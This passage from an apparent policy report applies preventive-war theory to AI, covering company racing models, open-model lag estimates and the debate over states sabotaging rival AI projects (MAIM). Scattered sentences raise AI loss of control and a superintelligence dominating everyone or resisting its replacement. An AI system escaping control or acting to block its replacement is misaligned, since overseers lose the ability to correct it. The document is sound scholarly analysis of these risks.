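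Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria, because an attacker would probably have to destroy about six sites instead of one. If each attack had a 90% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance of destroying all six would be 53%. Bombing also cannot remove the knowledge a country's scientists already have.

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime strikes did less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attacks came well before the target was close to having a bomb, which is also when a strike is hardest to defend under international law. An early strike is more likely to hit a programme that would never have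 produced a weapon.

### What the statistics show

To test the preventive motive across many wars, researchers need to know what leaders expected, because a rival's later strength may have surprised everyone. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model that predicts states' future power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that a state is more likely to attack a rival when the rival's expected chance of winning a future war between them rises. This supports the theory if leaders' expectations resembled the forecasts.

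*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. A history of violent conflict between the two states made this much more likely. The coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and a later team got the same result when it reran the analysis with the original data. If this is a logistic coefficient, a violent past multiplies the odds by about 17, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to more than 100, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

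The target's government matters too. Several democracies built or considered building the bomb, but Fuhrmann notes that every country that was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic. Growth alone is therefore a poor predictor of strikes. States attack rivals whose intentions they already fear, which limits how far models in which every growing rival is a potential killer apply.

In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Yet the United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it feared a wider war, and Indian officials worried about condemnation when they considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. A factor can decide individual cases without showing up in the overall pattern, especially if the states that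 expect the worst retaliation also fear the rival's bomb the most.

Pre-emptive wars seem to be very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Counts that include preventive wars are much higher. Between 19% and 33% of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, depending on the definitions.

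Fear therefore starts wars much less often than it made students press a button. The students could not talk to each other, an attack cost them very little, and whoever attacked first always disarmed the other side. Governments can usually talk, and even the winner of a war loses a great deal. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, heavy losses can stop fear of an attack from making an attack more attractive.

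Outcomes as grave as war offer fewer cases to study. Abbink and colleagues cite the political scientist Graham Allison, who found that 12 of 16 challenges by a rising power to a ruling power ended in war. Allison chose major rivalries, which were already more likely than most to end in war, and in some of them the rising side attacked, so his result cannot be read as a 75% chance that a declining leader strikes first.

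### Strikes that never came

Databases of wars leave out many successful preventive strikes, because researchers usually count a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. The raid on Osiraq killed 11. Strikes that a government considered and rejected are even harder to find. Fuhrmann names ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear sites but did not. In a few of these pairs, the target already had nuclear weapons. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African plant. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

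We know about these cases because someone kept a record or talked. Governments with closed archives may have rejected many more attacks, and a leader who dismissed the idea in private may have left no record. Researchers who study only the attacks that took place will therefore overestimate how often a rising rival provokes one.

People who study only the strikes that took place will overestimate how well strikes work. Suppose that possible strikes have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that leaders attack only when the chance is above 70%. The strikes that take place will succeed 85% of the time, but the full set of possible strikes would succeed only half the time. Israel attacked the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria when each had one essential site. Those strikes are weak evidence about the chance of disabling a programme with many sites, or with a site the attacker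 has not found.

Other missing cases make threats look less effective than they are. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a challenger that is sure the leader would detect and attack a weapons programme never starts one, so the data contain neither a strike nor an abandoned programme. A study of existing nuclear programmes therefore includes only the countries that the threat failed to deter.

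## AI companies: releasing early to avoid being second

A company that fears a faster-growing competitor can train its next AI system sooner, cut the testing short and release the system before the competitor is ready. It cannot lawfully destroy the competitor's data centres or break into its computers, but its motives for releasing early can be the same as those for a strike. The motive is pre-emptive if the company rushes because it expects a rival to release next month, and preventive if it rushes because it expects to be far behind in two years.

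A strike has to disable its target, so much of the earlier reasoning depended on q, the chance that it succeeds. But a company that releases first leaves its rival intact, and the rival may release something better a few months later. Rushing is therefore worthwhile only if the first company gains something its rival cannot easily take back, such as loyal customers or, at the extreme, a decisive strategic advantage.

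A strike mainly endangers its victim and, through retaliation, the attacker, whereas a dangerous AI system may harm everyone, including a rival that held back to be careful.

### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. The reasoning also fits two companies. Deploying first lowers a side's payoff by I. With probability s, the system is safe and the first mover wins a prize worth V, while in the simplest case the second side gets none of it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each side loses D.

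Deploying first is then worth

sV − (1 − s)D − I,

and coming second is worth

−(1 − s)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better than coming second if V is above I/s. But deployment breaks even only if V is at least

(I + (1 − s)D)/s.

With I = 1, s = 0.8 and D = 20, a company will race once the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deployment makes a loss on average until the prize is worth 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the prize V is 4, for example, deploying first is worth −1.8 and coming second is worth −4. Both companies would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the break-even point to 51.25 but leaves the racing threshold at 1.25.

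Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives. Waiting is then worth 0, and the attacker must count the whole expected loss from a failed strike. With the same numbers, and with s as the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the threshold for striking is 6.25, and it rises with D.

This contrast arises partly because Tan assumes that the rival stays peaceful in the nuclear case but deploys in the AI case. The size of the disaster also does little to restrain a nuclear power that is sure an attack is coming. In changkun's model of mutual fear, the loss from being destroyed likewise stops affecting the decision when striking has almost no downside.

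The pressure to race grows if a company believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's only 75%. By deploying first, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 1 when D = 20. That covers the cost of deployment, so the company should deploy however small the prize is. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If several companies each believe they are the safest, at most one of them is right.

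### What waiting can change

In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe does rise with time. It equals 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research reduces the risk. D cancels only because Tan compares the first and second movers at the same date of deployment. A company deciding today has to compare deploying now with waiting, and then D usually matters.

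The rival may not deploy at all. If r is the chance that it does, waiting is worth −r(1 − s)D, and the racing threshold becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − s)D)/s.

The rival may also deploy later, with a safer system. In that case, even a company certain to lose the prize by waiting gains something from the delay. The table shows how valuable the prize must be for the company to deploy now.

| What happens if the company waits | Threshold if D = 20 | Threshold if D = 200 |
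|---|---|---|
| Rival deploys at once, 80% safe | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rival deploys with probability 90% | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| Rival deploys with probability 50% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Rival deploys later, 90% safe | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Rival never deploys | 6.25 | 51.25 |

Tan's result is exact only in the first row. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back is a strong reason to wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar point about states in *Against racing to AGI*. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but find such certainty implausible and argue that a state can influence what its opponent does.

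Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, would not slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. But in every row except the first, a higher D makes companies more cautious. A disaster would also lower their estimate of s, though this has little effect in Tan's formula. If s fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the racing threshold would rise only from 1.25 to 2.

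A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until the prize was worth 11.25. Tan proposes two ways to raise the companies' threshold to that level. One is a private penalty of 2D, or 40 in the example, for a company whose system proves unsafe. Tan concedes that nobody could put up a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still help. He also suggests that a company should lose its deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, even if no harm follows. In his formula, a company pays the penalty only when its system is unsafe, which happens a fifth of the time here. If an uncertified company were sure to lose its deposit, a deposit of 8 would deter it as much as the penalty of 40.

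The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received 44% of it, the racing threshold would again be 11.25, and at 50% neither company would want to go first. The market for AI products already differs noticeably from a winner-takes-all contest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best freely downloadable model scores three points below the leader on a widely used index and costs 60% as much. Tan's winner-takes-all assumption fits a system that would let its owner dominate everyone else better than it fits a new chatbot.

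### Models in which restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

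Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the right side is 16. If c is 30, mutual restraint gives each country 60 and mutual acceleration gives it 30. But mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large c is, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so c cancels out as it does in Tan's model. Tan says the conclusions differ because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

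Restraint may be the riskier choice even before a race begins. In the example, a country that accelerates gains 16 if its rival also accelerates and loses 14 if its rival does not, so acceleration is risk-dominant. Restraint is the safer choice only if c is above 32, twice the level that makes restraint possible.

In a longer version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn income from lesser AI systems until it does. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint can last as long as accelerating adds no more than 3.5 to a country's income per round. If the chance is 5%, the limit is about 0.7. For companies that earn more by releasing sooner, restraint may therefore be hardest while AGI seems far away. The opposite holds if careful development is more profitable before AGI arrives.

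*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its system safe. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, and would then cause no catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the risk even if the rival races, so unlike in Tan's model, the harm from a catastrophe does not cancel out.

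The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty about the technology is low. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give these results:

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race if a catastrophe is less than | Both can pause if it is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 1.6 times |
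| 73% | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 79% | 3.1 times | 3.1 times |
| 88% | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |

If two equal states face a catastrophe between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. Above a ratio of 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. In the last row, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up if this ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6.

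In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the range in which racing is the only stable outcome is widest when the leader has a 79% chance of winning, although they describe racing as most likely near parity. This resembles the dangerous middle range in Levy's account of preventive war. The follower gains a lot by cutting corners, and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore it.

More uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes a pause easier, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the first threshold in the table from 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does letting the loser keep 30% of the value of winning. But the results are biased toward pausing, because the model assumes that a pausing state's system is perfectly safe.

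Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause may be closer to being met, because experts, voters and governments increasingly fear a loss of control. One of their examples is a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. Such polls do not show how a government or a company would weigh that danger against losing to a rival.

### Knowing how close a rival is

Better information helped keep the peace in many of the earlier models, but it can make an AI race more dangerous. According to Roussel and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can lead developers to skimp on safety, making a catastrophe more likely.

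A company that knows its rival is one week ahead can win by skipping two weeks of testing. If it knows only that the rival is somewhere between a year ahead and a year behind, with every position equally likely, skipping those two weeks raises its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. Most companies would then have little reason to take the risk.

Later work is less pessimistic about information. Abraham and colleagues cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, as a study of how to promote cooperation in a race by changing what the rivals know. Tan expects the effect of monitoring to depend on the stage of the race. A leader that can see its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful. Near the end, a follower that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything.

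What rivals learn about each other also matters. Abraham and colleagues want countries to be able to verify that a rival is not accelerating, since nobody can punish cheating they cannot detect. A company could in principle prove that it completes its safety tests without revealing how close it is to its next model, but in practice this is hard. Weapons inspectors in Iraq faced a similar problem, because they could not check the country's compliance without learning about its defences.

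### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest followers to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

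Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmark tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Public scores may therefore understate how far behind followers are.

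The leading AI companies are nearly tied. In Epoch AI's index for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The margins of error are larger than these differences. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, so a two-point gap represents perhaps a month or two of progress.

These leads are short compared with the time that safety work might need. In the earlier example with V = 4 and D = 20, if a company had a secure lead and another year of research would halve the remaining risk, it would have to wait about eight months before deployment broke even. A lead of one or two months would be far too short, but it would be enough if the risk halved every three months. Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends as much on the speed of safety research as on the rival.

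Mozilla measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time the task takes a person. The best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. These figures give a growth gap of about 0.62 a year, and the formula for the time to overtaking then predicts that open models will draw level in about 11 months.

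There are good reasons to doubt this forecast. Mozilla itself says the gap resets with every release cycle, and Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon Ergo 175. A follower may also grow quickly because it can copy what the leader has done, an advantage that would disappear as it caught up.

### What drives progress, and what stays hidden

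Satellites can show a company its rival's new data centres but not its new training methods, so estimating the rival's growth by counting its chips would miss much of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation went into training Anthropic's models, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

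Growth can also change speed without much warning. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as five years at the old rate. A rival that had extended the old trend would have badly underestimated OpenAI's progress.

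Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Rivals usually learn how good a model is when it comes out, which may be months after its developer finished training it. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If the leading company kept each model private for three months and the open-weight developers published theirs at once, the true ratio would be about 2.5, not Mozilla's 1.74. The public gaps among the leading companies are only a month or two, so differences in how long they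 keep models private could hide which one is ahead.

Companies have some reason to keep these secrets. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it and report on its safety practices. This could show rivals that Anthropic is being careful without revealing its methods, provided they trust the evaluators.

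*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the loss figures the company released give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but that shared safety measures are more urgent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

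Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss but warn that companies could cheat. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would do badly at predicting ordinary text. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and to use the time to find better training methods. A company that did so could obey the limit and still be far ahead when it was lifted.

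## States: attacking a rival's AI project

A company that falls behind in AI can work faster or release sooner. A government can also attack a rival state's AI project, for example by sabotaging it or bombing the data centres that train its models, to stop the project before it produces an AI that nobody else can match.

### Who expects to be weaker later

A state ahead in AI might attack to keep its monopoly, as General Groves suggested for atomic weapons in 1946. A state that is behind might attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It may be as strong as its rival in every other way, but it fears that AI will put it at a lasting disadvantage. In both cases, the attacker expects to be weaker later.

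Suppose that a monopoly on advanced AI makes a state four times as strong as a rival that would otherwise be its equal. A state with the monopoly would win a war 80% of the time today, but only 50% of the time once its rival catches up. A state whose rival is about to gain the monopoly would win 50% of the time today and 20% afterwards. In both cases, waiting lowers the state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. In the running example, where the whole prize is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the shift takes one year, the state with the monopoly strikes if war costs it less than 7. The state that fears a monopoly strikes only if war costs it less than 4, because it would have to fight at even odds.

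In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge that such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes from the version published by RAND, an American research organisation:

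- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well the available forms of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

Most of this list resembles Levy's. The last variable is broader than Levy's chance of a later war because it also covers a rival that never attacks but makes excessive demands once it is stronger. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up.

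The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the likelihood of "preventive attacks" rather than wars. Covert sabotage would be an attack but not a war if the victim never responded with force, so we can't infer how likely sabotage is from a low probability of war.

### What leaders believe

Nobody knows how much AGI would add to a state's power, so leaders would have to act on their beliefs about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This would make preventive war less likely, but would also lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of their own AI. Clark sees the same dilemma for government advisers, because convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make them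 more careful but may also give them a reason to attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in crisis exercises at RAND, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The participants already held these beliefs, so the exercises can't show that the beliefs caused the aggression. Participants also faced no real consequences for their advice. The haste is still worrying, because a leader who thinks there is no time will not wait to learn more.

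Public statements can feed such fears. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who took this as American policy would have reason to worry. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. He concedes, however, that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that need to attract investment.

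In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, urged the US government to study espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes as ways to stop China from reaching AGI first. His advice is not American policy. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that it would be reckless to bomb Chinese data centres over what they might do.

So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese officials, by most reports, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

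### The argument for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state bids for sole dominance in AI because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical damage.

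In their view, a rival's project threatens survival whether it goes well or badly, because a rival that keeps control of a superintelligence can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI itself becomes the danger.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, restates the argument as three premises. In the simplified case, the United States is ahead and China is behind, though the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason to attack because it has little hope of competing.

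1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives these premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, with the second and third assuming that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that all three are true. This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39% if each is ten percentage points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower.

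Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM is the safest available path. A reader can accept their prediction but reject this claim, because a standoff that slows AI development may also end in nuclear war. Delaney points out that the choice depends on how bad such a war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and how one values a future shared with China.

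### Would the state behind lose everything?

In a chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, Fearon argues that AGI will not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that wanted to escape that threat would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

Destroying a state's nuclear weapons means finding its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed in an attack that nobody could rehearse. If the attack took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 37%. The attack might survive some minor failures, but Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can also add decoys, move weapons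 at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A missile shield faces similar problems, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles would look for other ways to deliver a bomb.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, however much richer its enemies become. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk.

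If Fearon is right, being second to AGI is much less frightening and being first is worth less, which weakens both reasons for attacking. But his argument doesn't reassure states without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against present-day forces, and that the arms race to restore deterrence could be dangerous. Most importantly, Delaney's first premise is about what China expects. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the same volume that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it merely believes that a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

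Mazarr also doubts the premise, arguing that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment will give one country absolute power. New inventions also take years to test and manufacture. Such gradual change would make a sudden panic less likely, but it would not remove the preventive motive, because slow shifts in power can also create that motive in Krainin's model.

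Delaney notes that if AI improves very slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and if it improves very quickly, China may notice too late to act. MAIM therefore depends on a change that takes months or years. Delaney expects this pace because progress has been fairly steady, but the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 shows that such a trend can break.

### Would it attack?

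Suppose that China puts the chance that an American project will end in China's domination at u, and its loss in that case at V. Sabotage prevents this outcome with probability q. With probability e it sets off a nuclear war, in which China loses W. If the operation itself costs little, sabotage is worthwhile when

u × q × V > e × W.

With V = 100, W = 200, q = 50% and e = 2%, the right side is 4, so China should attack once u is above 8%. Each of the main objections to MAIM concerns one part of this formula.

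**Unclear red lines.** Nobody can say at what point an AI project becomes a mortal danger, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. Delaney gives two answers, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. The first is that a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are more cautious because it might. The second is that China could start with minor sabotage, which would show where its limits lie and leave time to negotiate. The second answer works only if AI progress is slow enough for both sides to understand the signals and respond.

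**Poor or late information.** *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. In Mazarr's later summary of the paper's case, intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would study the other with near paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

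The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose one American project in ten would end with China being dominated, and Chinese intelligence flags about 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the harmless ones. A flagged project then has a 31% chance of being dangerous. This is well above the 8% threshold, so China attacks, but 69% of its attacks hit harmless projects. As in Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq, an attacker can act reasonably on what it knows and still usually be wrong.

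Delaney expects China to be well informed because it has capable spies and American AI companies have weak security. But spies can report only what a project is doing now, and the project's consequences are much harder to predict. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might have good information and still be taken by surprise.

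In the Kreps and colleagues volume, Sarah Kreps also thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Openness would improve the estimate of u, but a faster race would leave less time to correct it if it were wrong.

**Sabotage may do too little.** Rehman and colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that the computing power for advanced AI is concentrated in relatively few places. An attacker could cause a delay by destroying only some of it. If the United States doubles its computing power every year, losing 29% of it would set the country back by six months, but a two-year delay would require destroying 75%.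 Even these figures overstate the delay if better algorithms drive most progress, as Kaplan reports, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on their remaining computers.

A short delay may not prevent domination, in which case q is low even if the attack goes as planned. The attack may also look like an attempt to take the lead. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a six-month American delay could put China ahead unless China also slowed its own work.

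**Escalation.** Attacking AI projects on a nuclear power's soil would be a major escalation, and the United States and China have not fought a direct war since both acquired nuclear weapons. But *The Manhattan Trap* warns that an attacker may hope to keep the fighting limited. A covert attack is especially tempting because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage, so secrecy tends to lower both q and e. He also warns that when an attacker has almost nothing to lose, even a tiny chance of success may make an attack worth trying.

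China may have better options than sabotage. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States do the expensive early research, steal or copy the results, and then try to put them to better use. Sabotage would interrupt that research. Stealing or copying works only while the American lead stays small or Chinese spies can still get at the models, and a shortage of computer chips might keep China from making full use of the results.

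### Would the other side give way?

For MAIM to deter the United States, the United States must expect racing to fail. If superintelligence is worth 100 to it and successful sabotage would leave it 50 worse off, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. Nuclear deterrence can work at much lower probabilities, because the punishment is far greater than anything an attacker could win.

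Mazarr sees a deeper difference, which is that MAIM keeps the peace through each side's readiness to attack first, rather than its ability to retaliate after an attack, as in the Cold War. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could also use it to block the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

If sabotage began, the United States could retaliate, or move its work to hardened or scattered sites and continue. It might also dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff. Delaney still thinks the United States would more likely than not give way. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and both countries could survive a negotiated slowdown. Giving way would be much easier if China offered to slow its own AI development too. But hawks in Washington might present any concession as surrender, and a president who gave in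 once might expect further demands.

### What each remedy changes

The sabotage formula also lets us compare proposals for avoiding an attack. Let V = 100, W = 200, q = 50% and e = 2%, as before. Suppose China believes there is a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get one if it is possible, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to crush China. Multiplying these gives u = 10%.

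| Change | Expected gain from sabotage | Expected loss from war | Does China attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Restraint lowers u to 5% | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| Resilience lowers q to 25% | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| Shared benefits lower V to 60 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Threats of retaliation raise e to 3% | 5 | 6 | No |
| Inspections lower u to 6% but raise q to 70% | 4.2 | 4 | Yes |

These numbers are invented and were chosen to make the gain and loss nearly equal. If the fear of domination were much greater, no single remedy in the table would be enough.

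#### Restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is the commitment problem again, made worse in two ways. First, breaking a promise that would have serious consequences for a country today may have few once that country has overwhelming power. Second, even if American leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, or the leaders themselves may change once domination is possible.

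Public promises are therefore weak, and American voters might not mind their government breaking one if the country seemed to gain. Patell and Guest put more hope in "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack its rivals' sovereignty, whoever was in charge. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Delaney adds that an AI with this rule would have to stop anyone from creating a replacement without it, and that the United States might refuse to accept such a strict constraint.

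Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest agree that full reassurance is probably impossible if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. But a real rival would be unsure of both its advantage and its intentions, and in the table the United States only has to convince China that it is half as likely to abuse its power. The restraint also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up later.

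#### Resilience

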